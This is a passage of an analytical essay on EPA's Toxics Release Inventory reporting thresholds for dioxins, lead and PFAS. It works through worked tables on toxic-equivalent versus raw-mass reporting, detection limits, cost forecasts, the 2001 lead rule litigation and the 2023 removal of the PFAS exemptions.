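One commenter's proposal would also have dealt with food. It kept the de minimis exemption for dioxins but lowered the cut-off to 100 parts per trillion, and it set a threshold of 0.002 pound (0.9 gram) TEQ. Meat at 10 parts per trillion would have fallen below that cut-off. EPA rejected this, as it rejected scaled-down exemptions for other PBT chemicals. The activity limit also suits the purpose better, because it depends on where the dioxins came from rather than how diluted they are.

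### Raw mass or toxic equivalents

Most commenters who addressed the question wanted facilities to report in toxic equivalents (TEQ), and some wanted the threshold in TEQ as well. Their main reason was that TEQ shows how toxic a release is. They also said that other federal and state programs already used it and that the public was familiar with it.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Dioxins made and released | 2 grams | 50 grams |
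| Weight of the compound | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Toxic equivalents | 1 gram | 0.05 gram |
| With a threshold of 0.1 gram raw mass | Reports | Reports |
| With a threshold of 0.1 gram TEQ | Reports | Does not report |

Plant B's release has 25 times the mass of Plant A's but a twentieth of its total toxicity. If the threshold were set in TEQ, Plant B could make up to 100 grams of its compound without having to report.

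EPA kept raw mass for both the threshold and the reports. It argued that each of the 17 compounds is toxic enough to qualify for the list by itself, so the public should know how much of each one enters the environment. The Act also requires facilities to report the annual "quantity" of a chemical, and every other chemical in the inventory is reported by mass. EPA added that some facilities might be able to estimate a total without knowing the mix of compounds, and could then report grams but not TEQ.

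EPA also objected that the weights change. The World Health Organization's revision cut the weights of the two compounds with eight chlorines by a factor of ten, from 0.001 to 0.0001. That raised the amount of either compound needed to make 0.1 gram TEQ from 100 grams to 1,000 grams. A plant making 300 grams of one of them could have dropped out of the database without reducing its releases. EPA could have written one set of weights into the rule, but it would then have needed a new rule to adopt each revision.

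This is EPA's best argument. EPA also argued, less convincingly, that a TEQ threshold would amount to a separate threshold for each compound according to its toxicity, and that Section 313 is not a program for communicating the government's judgments of risk. But the same rule set different thresholds for other chemicals according to how long they last and how much they accumulate, and those properties also affect risk.

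EPA did not fully answer the argument about cost either. One commenter said that quick biological tests could measure a sample's TEQ directly and would cost less than chemically analyzing each compound. EPA replied that using TEQ cannot be less work because a facility must know the mass of each compound before it can calculate the TEQ. That is true of the usual calculation, but the biological tests are meant to make that calculation unnecessary.

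Another suggestion was to set the threshold in TEQ and have facilities report the mass of each compound. Readers would have learned more about each facility, but fewer facilities would have reported, and the threshold would still have changed with every revision of the toxicity weights.

### One mix for the whole plant, then 17 separate amounts

Some commenters wanted a separate figure for each compound instead of a total in mass or TEQ. Different sources produce different mixes of compounds, so scientists can compare the mix in polluted sediment with the mix from a particular plant and sometimes trace the pollution to its source. A total in either unit loses this information. Separate figures also let anyone calculate the TEQ and update it when the weights change.

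EPA thought a separate report for each compound would be too burdensome, so facilities reported the total in grams. Those that knew the mix also gave the percentage of each compound. They could give either the mix that best represented all their releases together or their best mix for a single medium, such as air. They did not have to do any new analysis.

A single set of percentages could badly mislead readers if the mix differed between air and solid waste. For example, a plant might release 1 gram to air with an average weight of 0.1 and put 99 grams in a landfill with an average weight of 0.001.

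| | Mass | True TEQ | TEQ using the combined mix | TEQ using the air mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1 gram | 0.1 gram | 0.002 gram | 0.1 gram |
| Landfill | 99 grams | 0.099 gram | 0.197 gram | 9.9 grams |
| Total | 100 grams | 0.199 gram | 0.199 gram | 10 grams |

The combined mix gives the right total but understates the toxicity of the air release by a factor of 50. The air mix is correct for the air release but overstates the toxicity of the landfilled waste by a factor of 100.

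Under EPA's (2007) dioxin reporting rule, which took effect on July 9 of that year, facilities no longer report a single mix. They must now report the grams of each compound as well as the category total, and EPA calculates the TEQ from those amounts, according to its *Dioxin and Dioxin-Like Compounds Toxic Equivalency Information*. EPA's *Form R Schedule 1* (2018) has 17 rows for the compounds, with separate columns for leaks and other diffuse air emissions, smokestack emissions, and discharges to each stream.

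The 2007 rule kept the threshold at 0.1 gram of raw mass, so revised TEQ weights would not change who must report. It still gave readers most of what supporters of TEQ had wanted. But it came seven years after reporting began, and reports from the earlier years still have at most one dioxin mix for the whole plant.

### Results below the detection limit

A laboratory test can detect a compound only above a certain concentration. If the test detects none, the true concentration is between zero and that limit. Because the threshold is only 0.1 gram, how a facility with large volumes of gas treats such a result can decide whether it has to report.

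Suppose a plant releases a billion cubic metres of flue gas a year, and its laboratory detects none of the 17 compounds in it. The laboratory can detect each compound down to 0.01 nanogram per cubic metre. (A nanogram is a billionth of a gram.)

| How the plant counts an undetected compound | Estimated dioxins in a year | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|
| As zero | 0 | No |
| At half the detection limit | 0.085 gram | No |
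| At the detection limit | 0.17 gram | Yes |

One commenter cited this problem in EPA's rulemaking as a reason to set the threshold in TEQ. Most of the 17 compounds have low weights, so undetected amounts would add up to less. With the World Health Organization's revised weights, the 0.17 gram in the table becomes about 0.034 gram TEQ, well below 0.1. A TEQ threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but a plant with five times as much gas would still have the problem.

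In its reply on TEQ thresholds, EPA did not address undetected compounds, but it promised guidance consistent with its established test methods, including Method 23, its test for dioxins in smokestack gas. The version of Method 23 in force at the time counted undetected compounds as zero in the total. This means a plant does not have to report dioxins that nobody has found, but also that a less sensitive test can keep a plant out of the database by producing a lower total.

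Many facilities had no test results, and the Act did not require them to get any. To help them estimate, EPA published guidance in December 2000 with default emission factors, which give the amount of dioxin a type of process typically makes per unit of fuel or material. EPA drew the factors from a database of dioxin releases, a national inventory of sources and a draft study of human exposure.

If the default factor were 2 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of coal, a power station that burned 50,000 metric tons a year would reach the 0.1 gram threshold. Two stations that each burned 80,000 metric tons would both report making 0.16 gram, even if one actually made ten times as much dioxin as the other. A community can learn from reports based on default factors that a likely source is nearby, but not whether it is cleaner or dirtier than others of its type, or whether a change in its operation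 has made any difference.

### The first reports

EPA had forecast 1,475 dioxin reports a year. For 2000, facilities filed 1,274 (6,901 forms for all PBT chemicals minus 5,627 for the others). That is 86% of the forecast, compared with 32% for the other PBT chemicals together. At EPA's assumed average first-year cost of about $7,250 a report, the dioxin reports cost industry about $9.2 million.

The default factors may explain why this forecast was so much better. Facilities had them as a basis for estimates seven months before the normal deadline for the first reports, whereas the guidance for other PBT chemicals on EPA's list is dated a month after that deadline. This explanation is only plausible, because facilities may have had earlier versions of that guidance. The activity limit probably also helped, because it confined the forecast mainly to processes that EPA had already studied as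 sources of dioxin.

A low threshold has no effect on facilities outside the listed industries. EPA covered waste companies only if they came under the federal hazardous-waste rules or if their main business was recovering solvents for others. Ordinary municipal incinerators generally did not have to report, although they were among the largest known US sources of dioxins in the 1990s. Commenters said gaps like this would give the public an incomplete picture of PBT releases. EPA replied that the gaps were a reason to add more types of facility to the inventory, not to collect less from those already in it.

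## Lead: 100 pounds

EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead in a separate rule, published on January 17, 2001, three days before President Clinton left office. The threshold for lead and its compounds fell from 25,000 or 10,000 pounds to 100 pounds, except for lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze. Lead is an element, so nothing in the environment can destroy it. It therefore fits poorly into a scheme that sorts chemicals partly by how long they last, and much of the dispute over the rule was about whether that scheme should apply to metals at all.

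### From proposal to final rule

When EPA proposed lower thresholds for other PBT chemicals in January 1999, it had looked at only two lead compounds, tetramethyl and tetraethyl lead. It had checked whether the intact molecules accumulate in animals, but not whether the lead they release does. Many commenters asked EPA to include lead, some of them late in the comment period. According to EPA's August 3 proposal, *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (1999), the agency dealt with lead separately to avoid delaying the other chemicals.

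EPA proposed a threshold of 10 pounds. It also asked for comments on several ways to soften the rule. Two that it did not adopt were applying the lower threshold only to facilities that manufacture lead compounds and choosing whatever threshold would capture 75% to 80% of releases. It twice extended the comment deadline, finally to December 16, 1999, so that companies could first read the PBT rule of October 29. EPA received more than 800 comments, according to US district judge Paul Friedman (2002) in *Ad Hoc Metals Coalition v. Whitman*.

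EPA's final rule, *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001), set the threshold at 100 pounds. For lead, EPA also withdrew the de minimis exemption, Form A and range reporting of releases, as it had for the other PBT chemicals.

The rule took effect on February 16, 2001, but covered the whole of that year. Companies could object that they had to count lead they had handled in the 46 days before the rule was in force. For example, a plant that used 20 pounds of lead in those days and 90 pounds in the rest of the year would have had to report, even though counting from February 16 would have kept it below the 100-pound threshold.

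Very few plants could have had to report only because of the early weeks. At a steady rate of use, this would apply only to plants with yearly totals between 100 and about 114 pounds. Reports were not due until July 1, 2002, so facilities had time to estimate their use in those weeks. The complaint is stronger in principle, because companies had no reason in January 2001 to track such small amounts.

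### Every metal passes the persistence test

EPA distinguishes a chemical's persistence in a single medium, such as water, from its persistence in the environment as a whole. Lead can settle out of a lake's water into the sediment, and one lead compound can turn into another, but EPA counted neither change as a loss because neither destroys any lead. If a facility releases 10 pounds of lead a year, it will have added 100 pounds to the environment after ten years and 1,000 pounds after a century, and the total will keep growing as long as the releases continue.

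Many commenters wanted a different definition for metals. One proposed using how long a metal is available to organisms or stays inside them. These commenters argued that, under most conditions, lead soon binds to organic matter or settles out of water as carbonates and hydroxides, and that organisms then cannot take it up.

EPA considered availability separately and looked for places where lead stays available. Acidity affects availability most. Fish in more acidic water, with a pH of 6.0, accumulated three times as much lead as fish at a pH of 7.5. EPA estimated that almost 11,000 kilometres of US streams might be acidic enough to favour the release of lead, and it found more than 10,000 samples of acidic topsoil with little capacity to bind metals.

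EPA's evidence about lead already in sediment was less direct because it concerned another metal, cadmium. EPA cited an experiment in which researchers aerated sediment for a month and the concentration of cadmium rose by 200% to 400%. The commenters had cited studies in which dredging released no significant amount of lead.

A commenter also pointed out that, by EPA's own figures, less than 1% of the lead in soil may dissolve in water. EPA replied that children who swallow soil absorb lead from it anyway. That is a good answer for human exposure, and it shows that solubility in water is a poor guide to how much the body can absorb. EPA's evidence establishes that lead often can become available, but not how much of the lead from a typical plant will.

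Others argued that natural lead deserves different treatment because industry does not add to the total amount of lead in the earth. EPA agreed about the total but said that industry moves lead to places where people and animals are more likely to encounter it.

The persistence test still does not distinguish lead from other metals, since iron passes it just as easily. Commenters cited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that was drawing up common hazard criteria and had written that degradability, as applied to organic (carbon-based) compounds, has "limited or no meaning" for metals. EPA answered, correctly, that the OECD had not said metals do not persist and had asked only for care in using data on their bioaccumulation. But a test that every metal passes gives no reason to single out lead, so the case for a lower threshold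 had to rest on bioaccumulation.

### Bioaccumulation factors that change with the water

EPA's second test, the bioaccumulation factor, works best if the ratio of a chemical's concentration in an animal to its concentration in the water stays roughly the same as the water becomes more polluted. For many metals this ratio changes, because organisms take them up through active processes that they can partly regulate.

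Suppose a shellfish keeps the lead in its body at about 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, however much lead is in the water. The table shows how EPA's criteria would classify lead based on results from the same animal in three tanks.

| Lead in the water | Lead in the animal | Ratio | Result under EPA's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 microgram per litre | 2 milligrams per kilogram | 5,000 | Highly bioaccumulative |
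| 2 micrograms per litre | 2 milligrams per kilogram | 1,000 | Bioaccumulative |
| 20 micrograms per litre | 2 milligrams per kilogram | 100 | Neither |

The ratio is highest in the cleanest water, although the animal is equally contaminated in all three tanks. Some commenters concluded that EPA should use only ratios from higher concentrations, where the ratio is lower. Others wanted EPA to stop using such ratios for metals.

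EPA accepted that lead may follow this pattern in fish, algae and phytoplankton (tiny drifting plants). But in snails and bivalves such as mussels, the ratio hardly changed with the concentration, and in algae and phytoplankton, even the lowest ratio, from the most polluted water, was above 5,000. This resolves the objection for all of these organisms except fish, for which most ratios were low anyway.

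| Organism | Ratio of lead in the organism to lead in the water |
|---|---|
| Two species of freshwater fish | 42 and 45 |
| Four species of freshwater invertebrate | 499 to 1,700 |
| Eastern oyster | More than 1,000 |
| Blue mussel | Up to 4,985 |
| Algae and freshwater phytoplankton | More than 10,000 |
| Fat from the intestines of rainbow trout | Up to 17,300 |

Lead's classification in EPA's scheme depends on which measurements count. EPA gave algae the same importance as oysters or fish, and held that a low ratio from one study does not cancel a sound high ratio from another. Testing more species can therefore raise a chemical's classification but not lower it. That may be reasonable for a warning system, but it means that "bioaccumulative" describes the organisms that take up the most lead rather than a typical one.

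Several commenters noted that lead, unlike some other pollutants, becomes less concentrated at each step up the food chain. EPA replied that its criterion does not require a chemical to become more concentrated in predators, because anything that eats a contaminated mussel still swallows the lead. It cited 26 official advisories about lead in fish and shellfish from US waters as field evidence.

One commenter argued that older studies had overestimated the lead in natural waters because their samples were contaminated, and that researchers had therefore used too much lead in their experiments. EPA pointed out that this would make the true ratios higher than the published ones. The commenter also argued that the absolute amount of lead in the animals was too small to be a risk. EPA dismissed this argument, saying that its criteria do not require a risk assessment.

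### Lead in people

EPA had much better evidence that lead accumulates in humans. Adults absorb about 10% of the lead they swallow and usually keep less than 5% of what they absorb. Children absorb up to 40% and keep a larger share. If each swallows 100 micrograms, the adult usually keeps less than half a microgram, while the child may keep more than 2. Children probably absorb more because lead enters the body by the same route as calcium, which they need for their growing bones.

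Lead has a half-life of one to two months in blood, but its half-life in bone can exceed 20 years. If daily intake is constant, the level in blood stops rising after about six months, while the amount in bone tends to keep growing. Bone holds about 70% of the body's lead in childhood and as much as 95% in old age.

When the body draws calcium from bone, as it does in pregnancy, breastfeeding and osteoporosis, it also releases stored lead into the blood. Old deposits may supply up to half of the lead in a person's blood, and lead in a pregnant woman's blood can reach the fetus.

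EPA also cited national survey data showing that about 4.4% of American children aged one to five, nearly 900,000, had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. At the time, the Centers for Disease Control called for action at that level. The share had been 88% in 1976, before the phase-out of leaded gasoline.

According to EPA, no commenter disputed the human evidence. Some argued that it should not count because the new reports would not reduce the exposures that matter. EPA answered that whether lead accumulates in people does not depend on where the lead came from. That is right about how to classify lead, but the commenters were asking whether the rule would be useful.

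Researchers also cannot calculate the ratio of lead in a person to lead in the surrounding water, as they can for a mussel, so the human data could not show whether lead's ratio was above or below 5,000.

### Why EPA stopped at 100 pounds

EPA originally proposed putting lead in the 10-pound tier, for chemicals that are highly persistent and highly bioaccumulative. By January 2001, commenters and other federal agencies had challenged the evidence that lead was "highly bioaccumulative". EPA still thought the evidence pointed that way, but it admitted that its proposal had not explained how human data could separate the 10-pound tier from the 100-pound tier. It therefore classified lead as highly persistent and "at the least, bioaccumulative", which gave it a 100-pound threshold.

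EPA took the 100-pound threshold from lead's tier. It compared the reports it would receive at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 pounds only to check that 100 pounds would not be unduly burdensome and would bring in reports from a range of industries. Many commenters had asked for a threshold of zero or 1 pound. Others wanted EPA to base the threshold on the share of releases it would capture. EPA answered, as it had in the PBT rule, that it could not reliably estimate releases in advance.

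EPA planned to ask its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, whether lead was highly bioaccumulative. If the board said yes, EPA could cut the threshold to 10 pounds. EPA also wanted advice on how to apply the PBT criteria to metals in general, including which species and types of data to use. That advice could have undermined the 100-pound threshold, because EPA had relied on its own choice of species and data when it classified lead as bioaccumulative.

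Some commenters argued that Congress could not constitutionally leave the choice of threshold to EPA. When Congress delegates a decision, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and in 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled against EPA's air quality standards on this ground. The commenters said the Act contains no principle for lowering thresholds and would even allow a threshold of zero. EPA replied that its discretion was narrow because it could only choose a number between zero and the existing thresholds, and whatever it chose, facilities with fewer than ten employees would remain exempt and nobody would have to take new measurements. The Supreme Court reversed the air quality ruling in February 2001, which weakened the objection considerably.

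### Stainless steel, brass and bronze

Lead in stainless steel, brass and bronze kept the old thresholds of 25,000 and 10,000 pounds, along with the de minimis exemption and the other reliefs. A factory that processes 1 million pounds of brass with 2% lead therefore processes 20,000 pounds of lead and does not have to report. A factory that processes 300 pounds of solder with 37% lead processes 111 pounds of lead and must report.

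Many commenters assumed that EPA considered lead in these alloys safe because it is locked into the metal. They asked for the same treatment for aluminium, carbon steel, galvanized wire, solder, glass and ceramic glazes. According to one comment, the lead in aluminium is incidental and much less concentrated than in the favoured alloys, to which manufacturers add lead deliberately.

EPA said it had made no finding about the safety of any alloy. It was already reviewing a petition about the reporting of metals in stainless steel, brass and bronze, and it did not want to change the rules for them before finishing the review. Producers of other materials could file their own petitions with supporting data.

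The explanation is coherent, but it means that EPA based the scope of the exception on the subject of a petition rather than on any known difference in hazard. EPA had made a broader exception in 1999, when it left vanadium in all alloys off the list while the same review was under way. It acknowledged the inconsistency by promising to revisit the vanadium decision.

### The forecast of 9,813 reports

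About 1,900 facilities reported on lead for 1998, and together they released or managed as waste more than a billion pounds of it. EPA expected the new threshold to add 9,813 reports a year, bringing the number of reporting facilities to roughly six times the 1998 figure. It estimated that the change would cost industry $80 million in the first year and $40 million a year afterwards, and would cost the agency itself $1.2 million in the first year and $775,000 a year afterwards.

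| Industry | Additional reports | First-year cost to industry | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | 3,501 | $26.0 million | $7,400 |
| Primary metals, including smelters and steel mills | 1,945 | $11.9 million | $6,100 |
| Fuel depots | 616 | $3.5 million | $5,700 |
| Power stations | 574 | $3.0 million | $5,300 |
| Metal mining | 127 | $0.8 million | $6,000 |
| Printing | 41 | $2.6 million | $64,500 |
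| Measuring and photographic equipment | 7 | $0.7 million | $103,000 |
| Chemical wholesalers | 0 | $0.3 million | No reports |
| All industries, including others | 9,813 | $80.4 million | $8,200 |

More than a third of the expected reports were from makers of electrical equipment, which use lead solder. The trade association for circuit board makers said only about 10% of plants in its industry reported to the TRI on any chemical, and 80% to 90% would have to report for the first time. Across all industries, EPA expected about 40% of the affected facilities to be new to the TRI.

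The last rows of the table show the cost of checking against the threshold, which a count of reports leaves out. Every facility with ten or more employees in a listed industry has to find out whether it exceeds the threshold. EPA allowed an average of 1.6 hours for this in the first year and 0.4 hours in later years. In printing, the checking would cost thousands of dollars for each report it produced, and among chemical wholesalers it would produce no reports.

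The forecast depended heavily on trace contamination in a single fuel, as it had with fuel oil in the earlier PBT rule. In a footnote to its analysis of the proposal, EPA estimated that 35,376 more facilities would have to report at a 10-pound threshold if natural gas contained as much lead as the available measurements suggested. That is more than three times the total forecast for the final rule.

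EPA had left these facilities out because it doubted the measurements, which may have picked up lead from oil residues in the same equipment. After commenters objected, EPA found a study that had detected no lead in natural gas. Even if the gas contained lead at the study's detection limit, a manufacturer that burned more gas than 90% of the others would take in 0.05 pound of lead a year, one two-thousandth of the new threshold.

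EPA estimated that a facility new to the TRI would spend up to 110 hours on the rule in the first year and about 50 hours a year after that. The first year's work would take about 0.5% of the working hours at the smallest facility covered. EPA expected the rule to affect about 4,100 small businesses. It estimated that fewer than 250 of them would face costs between 1% and 3% of their revenue in the first year, and that none would face costs above 1% of revenue in later years.

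Commenters objected that revenue is the wrong measure. A company with a 3% profit margin loses a third of its profit by spending 1% of its revenue on reports. But few companies seem to have expected such costs. In an informal survey by the circuit board makers' association, only 5 of the 260 small businesses that replied thought the rule would cost them more than 1% of revenue. The businesses were responding to the proposed 10-pound threshold, which would have been stricter.

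### The new administration's review

When President Bush's appointee Christine Todd Whitman took over EPA, opponents of the rule asked her to suspend it. One was the Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms before other federal agencies. It made its case in *EPA Review of Lead Toxic Release Inventory Reporting Rule*, a letter to Whitman dated April 9, 2001.

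The letter's first objection was to the science. EPA's handbook required outside review of major scientific work behind important rules, yet EPA issued the rule before the Science Advisory Board looked at it. The SBA Office of Advocacy wrote that, according to what an EPA scientist told its staff, the agency did this because it expected the board to say no. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves little weight.

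The letter's other evidence is easier to check. In 1995, EPA's water office used much the same data on lead and found that no metal was a PBT chemical. In 2000, the World Wildlife Fund, an environmental group with no stake in weaker rules, wrote that the PBT concept "does not really allow for priority setting" among metals, since all of them persist.

Using EPA data, the office estimated in its letter that about 900 circuit board manufacturers would each report an average of 5 pounds of lead released to air, at a total first-year cost of about $5 million, or roughly $1,100 a pound. Their combined releases of 4,500 pounds would be less than 0.1% of the 7.8 million pounds of lead that entered the air each year. The office also predicted that 1,000 or more fuel depots would spend $4 million to report almost no releases, because the lead in fuel escapes when the fuel is burned elsewhere. EPA's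 forecast for depots was lower, at 616 reports and $3.5 million.

A share of the national total is a poor measure of conditions near a particular plant, because the effect on neighbours depends on how far the lead spreads. Suppose 5 pounds a year settles evenly around a plant and mixes into the top 2 centimetres of soil, which weigh about 26 kilograms per square metre. According to EPA, many soils contain lead at 20 parts per million.

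| Distance over which the lead settles | Added to the soil each year | Time to add 20 parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 0.03 part per million | About 700 years |
| 100 metres | 2.8 parts per million | About 7 years |

On these assumptions, the office was right about the wider area but could be wrong about the houses across the street. Real deposits would be uneven, and rain would carry some of the lead away. The fuel depots support the office's case better, because a depot with no releases adds no lead at any distance. EPA's best reply, which it gave in the PBT rule, is that the full report still shows waste.

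The SBA Office of Advocacy did not want to keep the old thresholds permanently. It considered lead more toxic than most chemicals on the list and suggested a threshold of about 1,000 pounds, set without reference to the PBT criteria. It said this would probably capture far more than 80% of the releases that the old thresholds missed, but it gave no calculation for that figure. It also did not explain why it wrote of spending "hundreds of millions of dollars annually" when the only estimate it cited was EPA's $80 million for the first year.

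Whitman's EPA kept the rule later in April. The advocacy group Environmental Defense welcomed the decision in a press release, *Environmental Defense Praises EPA's Lead Reporting Standards*. The group said that nearly 900,000 young children had too much lead in their blood and that the reports would help identify the sources. It also wanted EPA to lower the threshold for cadmium and other heavy metals.

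The Environmental Defense Fund offered no evidence that industrial plants with small releases accounted for much of the lead in those children. The large improvement since 1976 had followed a phase-out of lead in gasoline, which the TRI did not cause. The TRI also leaves out old house paint and vehicle exhaust. Parents could learn from the reports whether a nearby plant handled lead, but for many of the 900,000 children the source may have been at home.

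### The lawsuit

On April 10, the day after the SBA letter, a group of trade associations called the Ad Hoc Metals Coalition sued EPA in federal court in Washington. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, filed its own suit on April 27, and the court combined the two cases.

In such a case, the judge normally considers only the documents that the agency had before it when it decided. The plaintiffs said that EPA had left out documents critical of the rule. One was the transcript of a workshop that an EPA office co-sponsored on January 19, 2000, about a month after the comment period closed. Scientists from EPA, universities and industry discussed the PBT methods there. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the speakers offered only views contrary to EPA's approach, and no EPA scientist tried to defend it.

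EPA told the court that its file already contained plenty of criticism and that the plaintiffs had not shown that EPA relied on the missing documents. On September 26, 2002, Friedman granted the plaintiffs' request in part. He found that EPA had considered several of the documents, and he added to the record the workshop transcript and comments on a presentation that industry scientists gave EPA in August 2000. He refused to add thirteen letters in which industry representatives had urged EPA to take account of the transcript.

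The ruling gave the plaintiffs better evidence for their argument about metals but did not decide whether the rule was lawful. The 100-pound threshold is still in force, and EPA has not made the further cut to 10 pounds.

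## PFAS: 100 pounds, with exemptions kept and then removed

EPA set lead's 100-pound threshold under its scheme for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals. In 2019, Congress set the same threshold by law for a group of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS). The de minimis exemption and Form A stayed available for PFAS until the end of 2023, so the first four years of reports show the effect of a low threshold without the other changes EPA had made for PBT chemicals.

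### A threshold set by Congress

PFAS are synthetic compounds with a chain of carbon atoms in which fluorine has replaced some or all of the hydrogen. Carbon-fluorine bonds are strong, so many PFAS last a very long time in the environment. Some stay in the human body for months or years, and most people in the United States have had some exposure, according to EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023). Scientists and regulators do not agree on exactly which compounds count as PFAS.

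The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 became law on December 20, 2019. Its TRI provisions, codified in the US Code as *Additions to toxics release inventory* (2020), cover several PFAS by name, including PFOA, PFOS and GenX, and others by reference to existing EPA rules. EPA identified 172 PFAS that met these criteria and whose identities were not confidential. The act added them to the TRI on January 1, 2020, each with a threshold of 100 pounds.

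More PFAS are added to the list every January without EPA having to propose them. One trigger is a final toxicity value, which is EPA's estimate of how much of a chemical people can safely take in. Another is an EPA rule that classifies a use of the chemical as a significant new use. Neither depends on the half-lives and bioaccumulation factors that EPA used to sort PBT chemicals into tiers. Congress didn't explain why it chose 100 pounds, though it presumably had EPA's 100-pound tier in mind. It told EPA to decide within five years of each listing whether the threshold needed changing.

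### Four years with the exemptions in place

Congress changed the threshold but left EPA's exemptions in place. According to a notice from IHMM, which certifies hazardous materials managers, the usual TRI exemptions were available for the new chemicals in the first reporting year. Facilities also used Form A for PFAS, filing nine for 2020 and nine for 2021, by EPA's count.

The table gives the number of reports for three of the four years. The figures for 2023 come from EPA (2024).

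| Year | PFAS on the list | PFAS reported | Facilities | Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 172 | 43 | 38 | 89 |
| 2021 | 176 | 43 | 42 | 87 |
| 2023 | 189 | 46 | 61 | 168 |

The counts vary a little between sources, probably because facilities send in late forms and corrections. Kelley Drye's *EPA Requires TRI Reporting of Small Concentrations of PFAS*, a law firm's note to clients, puts the 2021 total at 92 forms from 45 facilities. That was about one in 825 TRI forms for the year. Kelley Drye contrasted it with some 120,000 facilities that may handle PFAS. This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because many of those facilities may be outside the listed industries, have fewer than ten employees or use less than 100 pounds of any one listed PFAS.

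Still, 38 facilities is very few for chemicals in such wide use. EPA noticed that most of the reports came from companies that manufacture PFAS or dispose of waste. Few came from companies that process PFAS or use them in products, many of which contain less than 1% PFAS. EPA concluded that most processors and users may have relied on the de minimis exemption. The pattern is consistent with that, because a company that deliberately makes a PFAS cannot use the exemption. But the same pattern would appear if many users never learned that their materials contained PFAS, since suppliers did not have to disclose concentrations below the cut-off.

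Environmental groups sued over the exemptions, which they called loopholes. According to Earthjustice's *EPA Issues Final Rule to Close Loopholes in PFAS Reporting*, the exemptions let factories and military bases avoid disclosing their PFAS releases.

The exemptions cannot fully explain the low numbers, because the number of forms nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, while the exemptions were still in force and the list grew by only 13 chemicals.

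### The 2023 rule

In December 2022, EPA proposed removing the exemptions, and it published the final rule on October 31, 2023. The rule added the PFAS that Congress had listed, and any that are listed automatically later, to EPA's "chemicals of special concern", which already included the PBT chemicals. Starting with the 2024 reporting year, facilities must count any PFAS they know are present, whatever the concentration, and file Form R. They can no longer report small releases as ranges.

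EPA repeated most of its reasons from 1999 and added a new one about Form A, the short form. The form's 500-pound limit on waste excludes releases from accidents and clean-ups, so a plant with 300 pounds of ordinary PFAS waste and a 600-pound spill could have used it without disclosing either amount. Range reporting was also a concern, because many of the amounts reported for 2020 and 2021 were below 1,000 pounds.

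Many of the 36 commenters objected that EPA had not shown that PFAS met the criteria for chemicals of special concern. EPA answered that Congress had indicated concern about small quantities by setting the threshold at 100 pounds, and that the exemptions were inconsistent with that concern. It also cited the persistence of PFAS and growing evidence that they harm health.

This reverses the reasoning in the PBT rule, where EPA used evidence about persistence and bioaccumulation to set a threshold. For PFAS, EPA treated the threshold as evidence that small quantities matter. That is a reasonable reading of what Congress wanted, since a 100-pound threshold has little effect on mixtures if facilities may ignore everything below 1%. But this reading does not establish that each of the 189 PFAS then on the list would have met EPA's earlier tests, and EPA did not claim that it did.

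EPA expected the rule to produce between 623 and 2,015 additional Form Rs a year, at a cost of $3.3 million to $10.7 million in the first year and $1.6 million to $5.1 million in later years. At either end of the range, that is about $5,300 per additional report in the first year and $2,500 after that. Most comments were about these estimates, and most of those said EPA had set them too low. EPA updated its wage figures and raised its estimate of the work for suppliers but made no substantive change to the rule.

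### A coating with 0.5% PFAS

EPA illustrated the effect of the de minimis exemption with 100,000 pounds of a mixture that contains 0.5% of a listed PFAS. Suppose a factory applies the mixture to fabric as a coating over a year, and the PFAS is not a carcinogen, so the exemption's cut-off is 1%. The coating contains 500 pounds of the PFAS, five times the reporting threshold.

| Rules | PFAS the factory counts | What it files |
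|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRI thresholds and exemptions | None | Nothing |
| 100-pound threshold with exemptions, 2020 to 2023 | None | Nothing |
| De minimis exemption removed but Form A kept (hypothetical) | 500 pounds, if it knows the concentration | Form A, without quantities |
| 2023 rule, from 2024 | 500 pounds, which it can calculate from the supplier's notice | Form R, with quantities |

This factory would have filed nothing even if Congress had set the threshold at 1 pound. A competitor whose coating contained exactly 1% PFAS would have had to report after using 10,000 pounds of it.

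The hypothetical row shows why EPA also had to remove Form A. Unless it also discards old stock, a factory that uses 500 pounds of a chemical in a year cannot create more than 500 pounds of waste from it, so it would always have qualified for this short form and disclosed no quantities.

EPA kept one other exemption, so facilities still do not have to count PFAS in "articles", which are finished items that keep their shape and release none of the chemical in normal processing or use. A company that assembles furniture from PFAS-treated fabric might therefore not have to report.

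### What suppliers must disclose

The supplier's notice in the last row of the table is also new. EPA kept the de minimis exemption for these notices in 1999. In 2023, it decided that customers did not always have the information they needed, and it ended that exemption for every chemical of special concern, including lead, mercury and the other PBT chemicals.

EPA had found that fuel oil suppliers often did not disclose the polycyclic aromatic compounds in their product, although the concentration varies considerably. Some suppliers of metal products did not mention small amounts of lead. In 1999, EPA had assumed that many PBT chemicals were by-products and that few facilities would therefore buy them in mixtures. But for 2021, none of the 55 Form Rs for the flame retardant tetrabromobisphenol A listed it as a by-product.

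The finding about fuel oil helps explain why facilities filed far fewer reports on these compounds for 2000 than EPA had forecast. A manufacturer that burned the oil could easily have had no basis for an estimate if its supplier did not disclose the compounds. This is only a partial explanation, because EPA did not say how many suppliers left the information out.

EPA considered exempting small shipments from the notice requirement, but a customer may receive many of them. Suppose a plant gets 2,000 pounds of a product every month, and a listed PFAS makes up 0.9% of it. Each delivery contains 18 pounds of the PFAS, well below the 100-pound threshold, but the year's total is 216 pounds. An exemption for shipments with less than 100 pounds of the PFAS would have left the plant unaware that it had to report. Under EPA's approach, however, suppliers must also notify customers who will never come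 near the threshold.

### The first data without the exemptions

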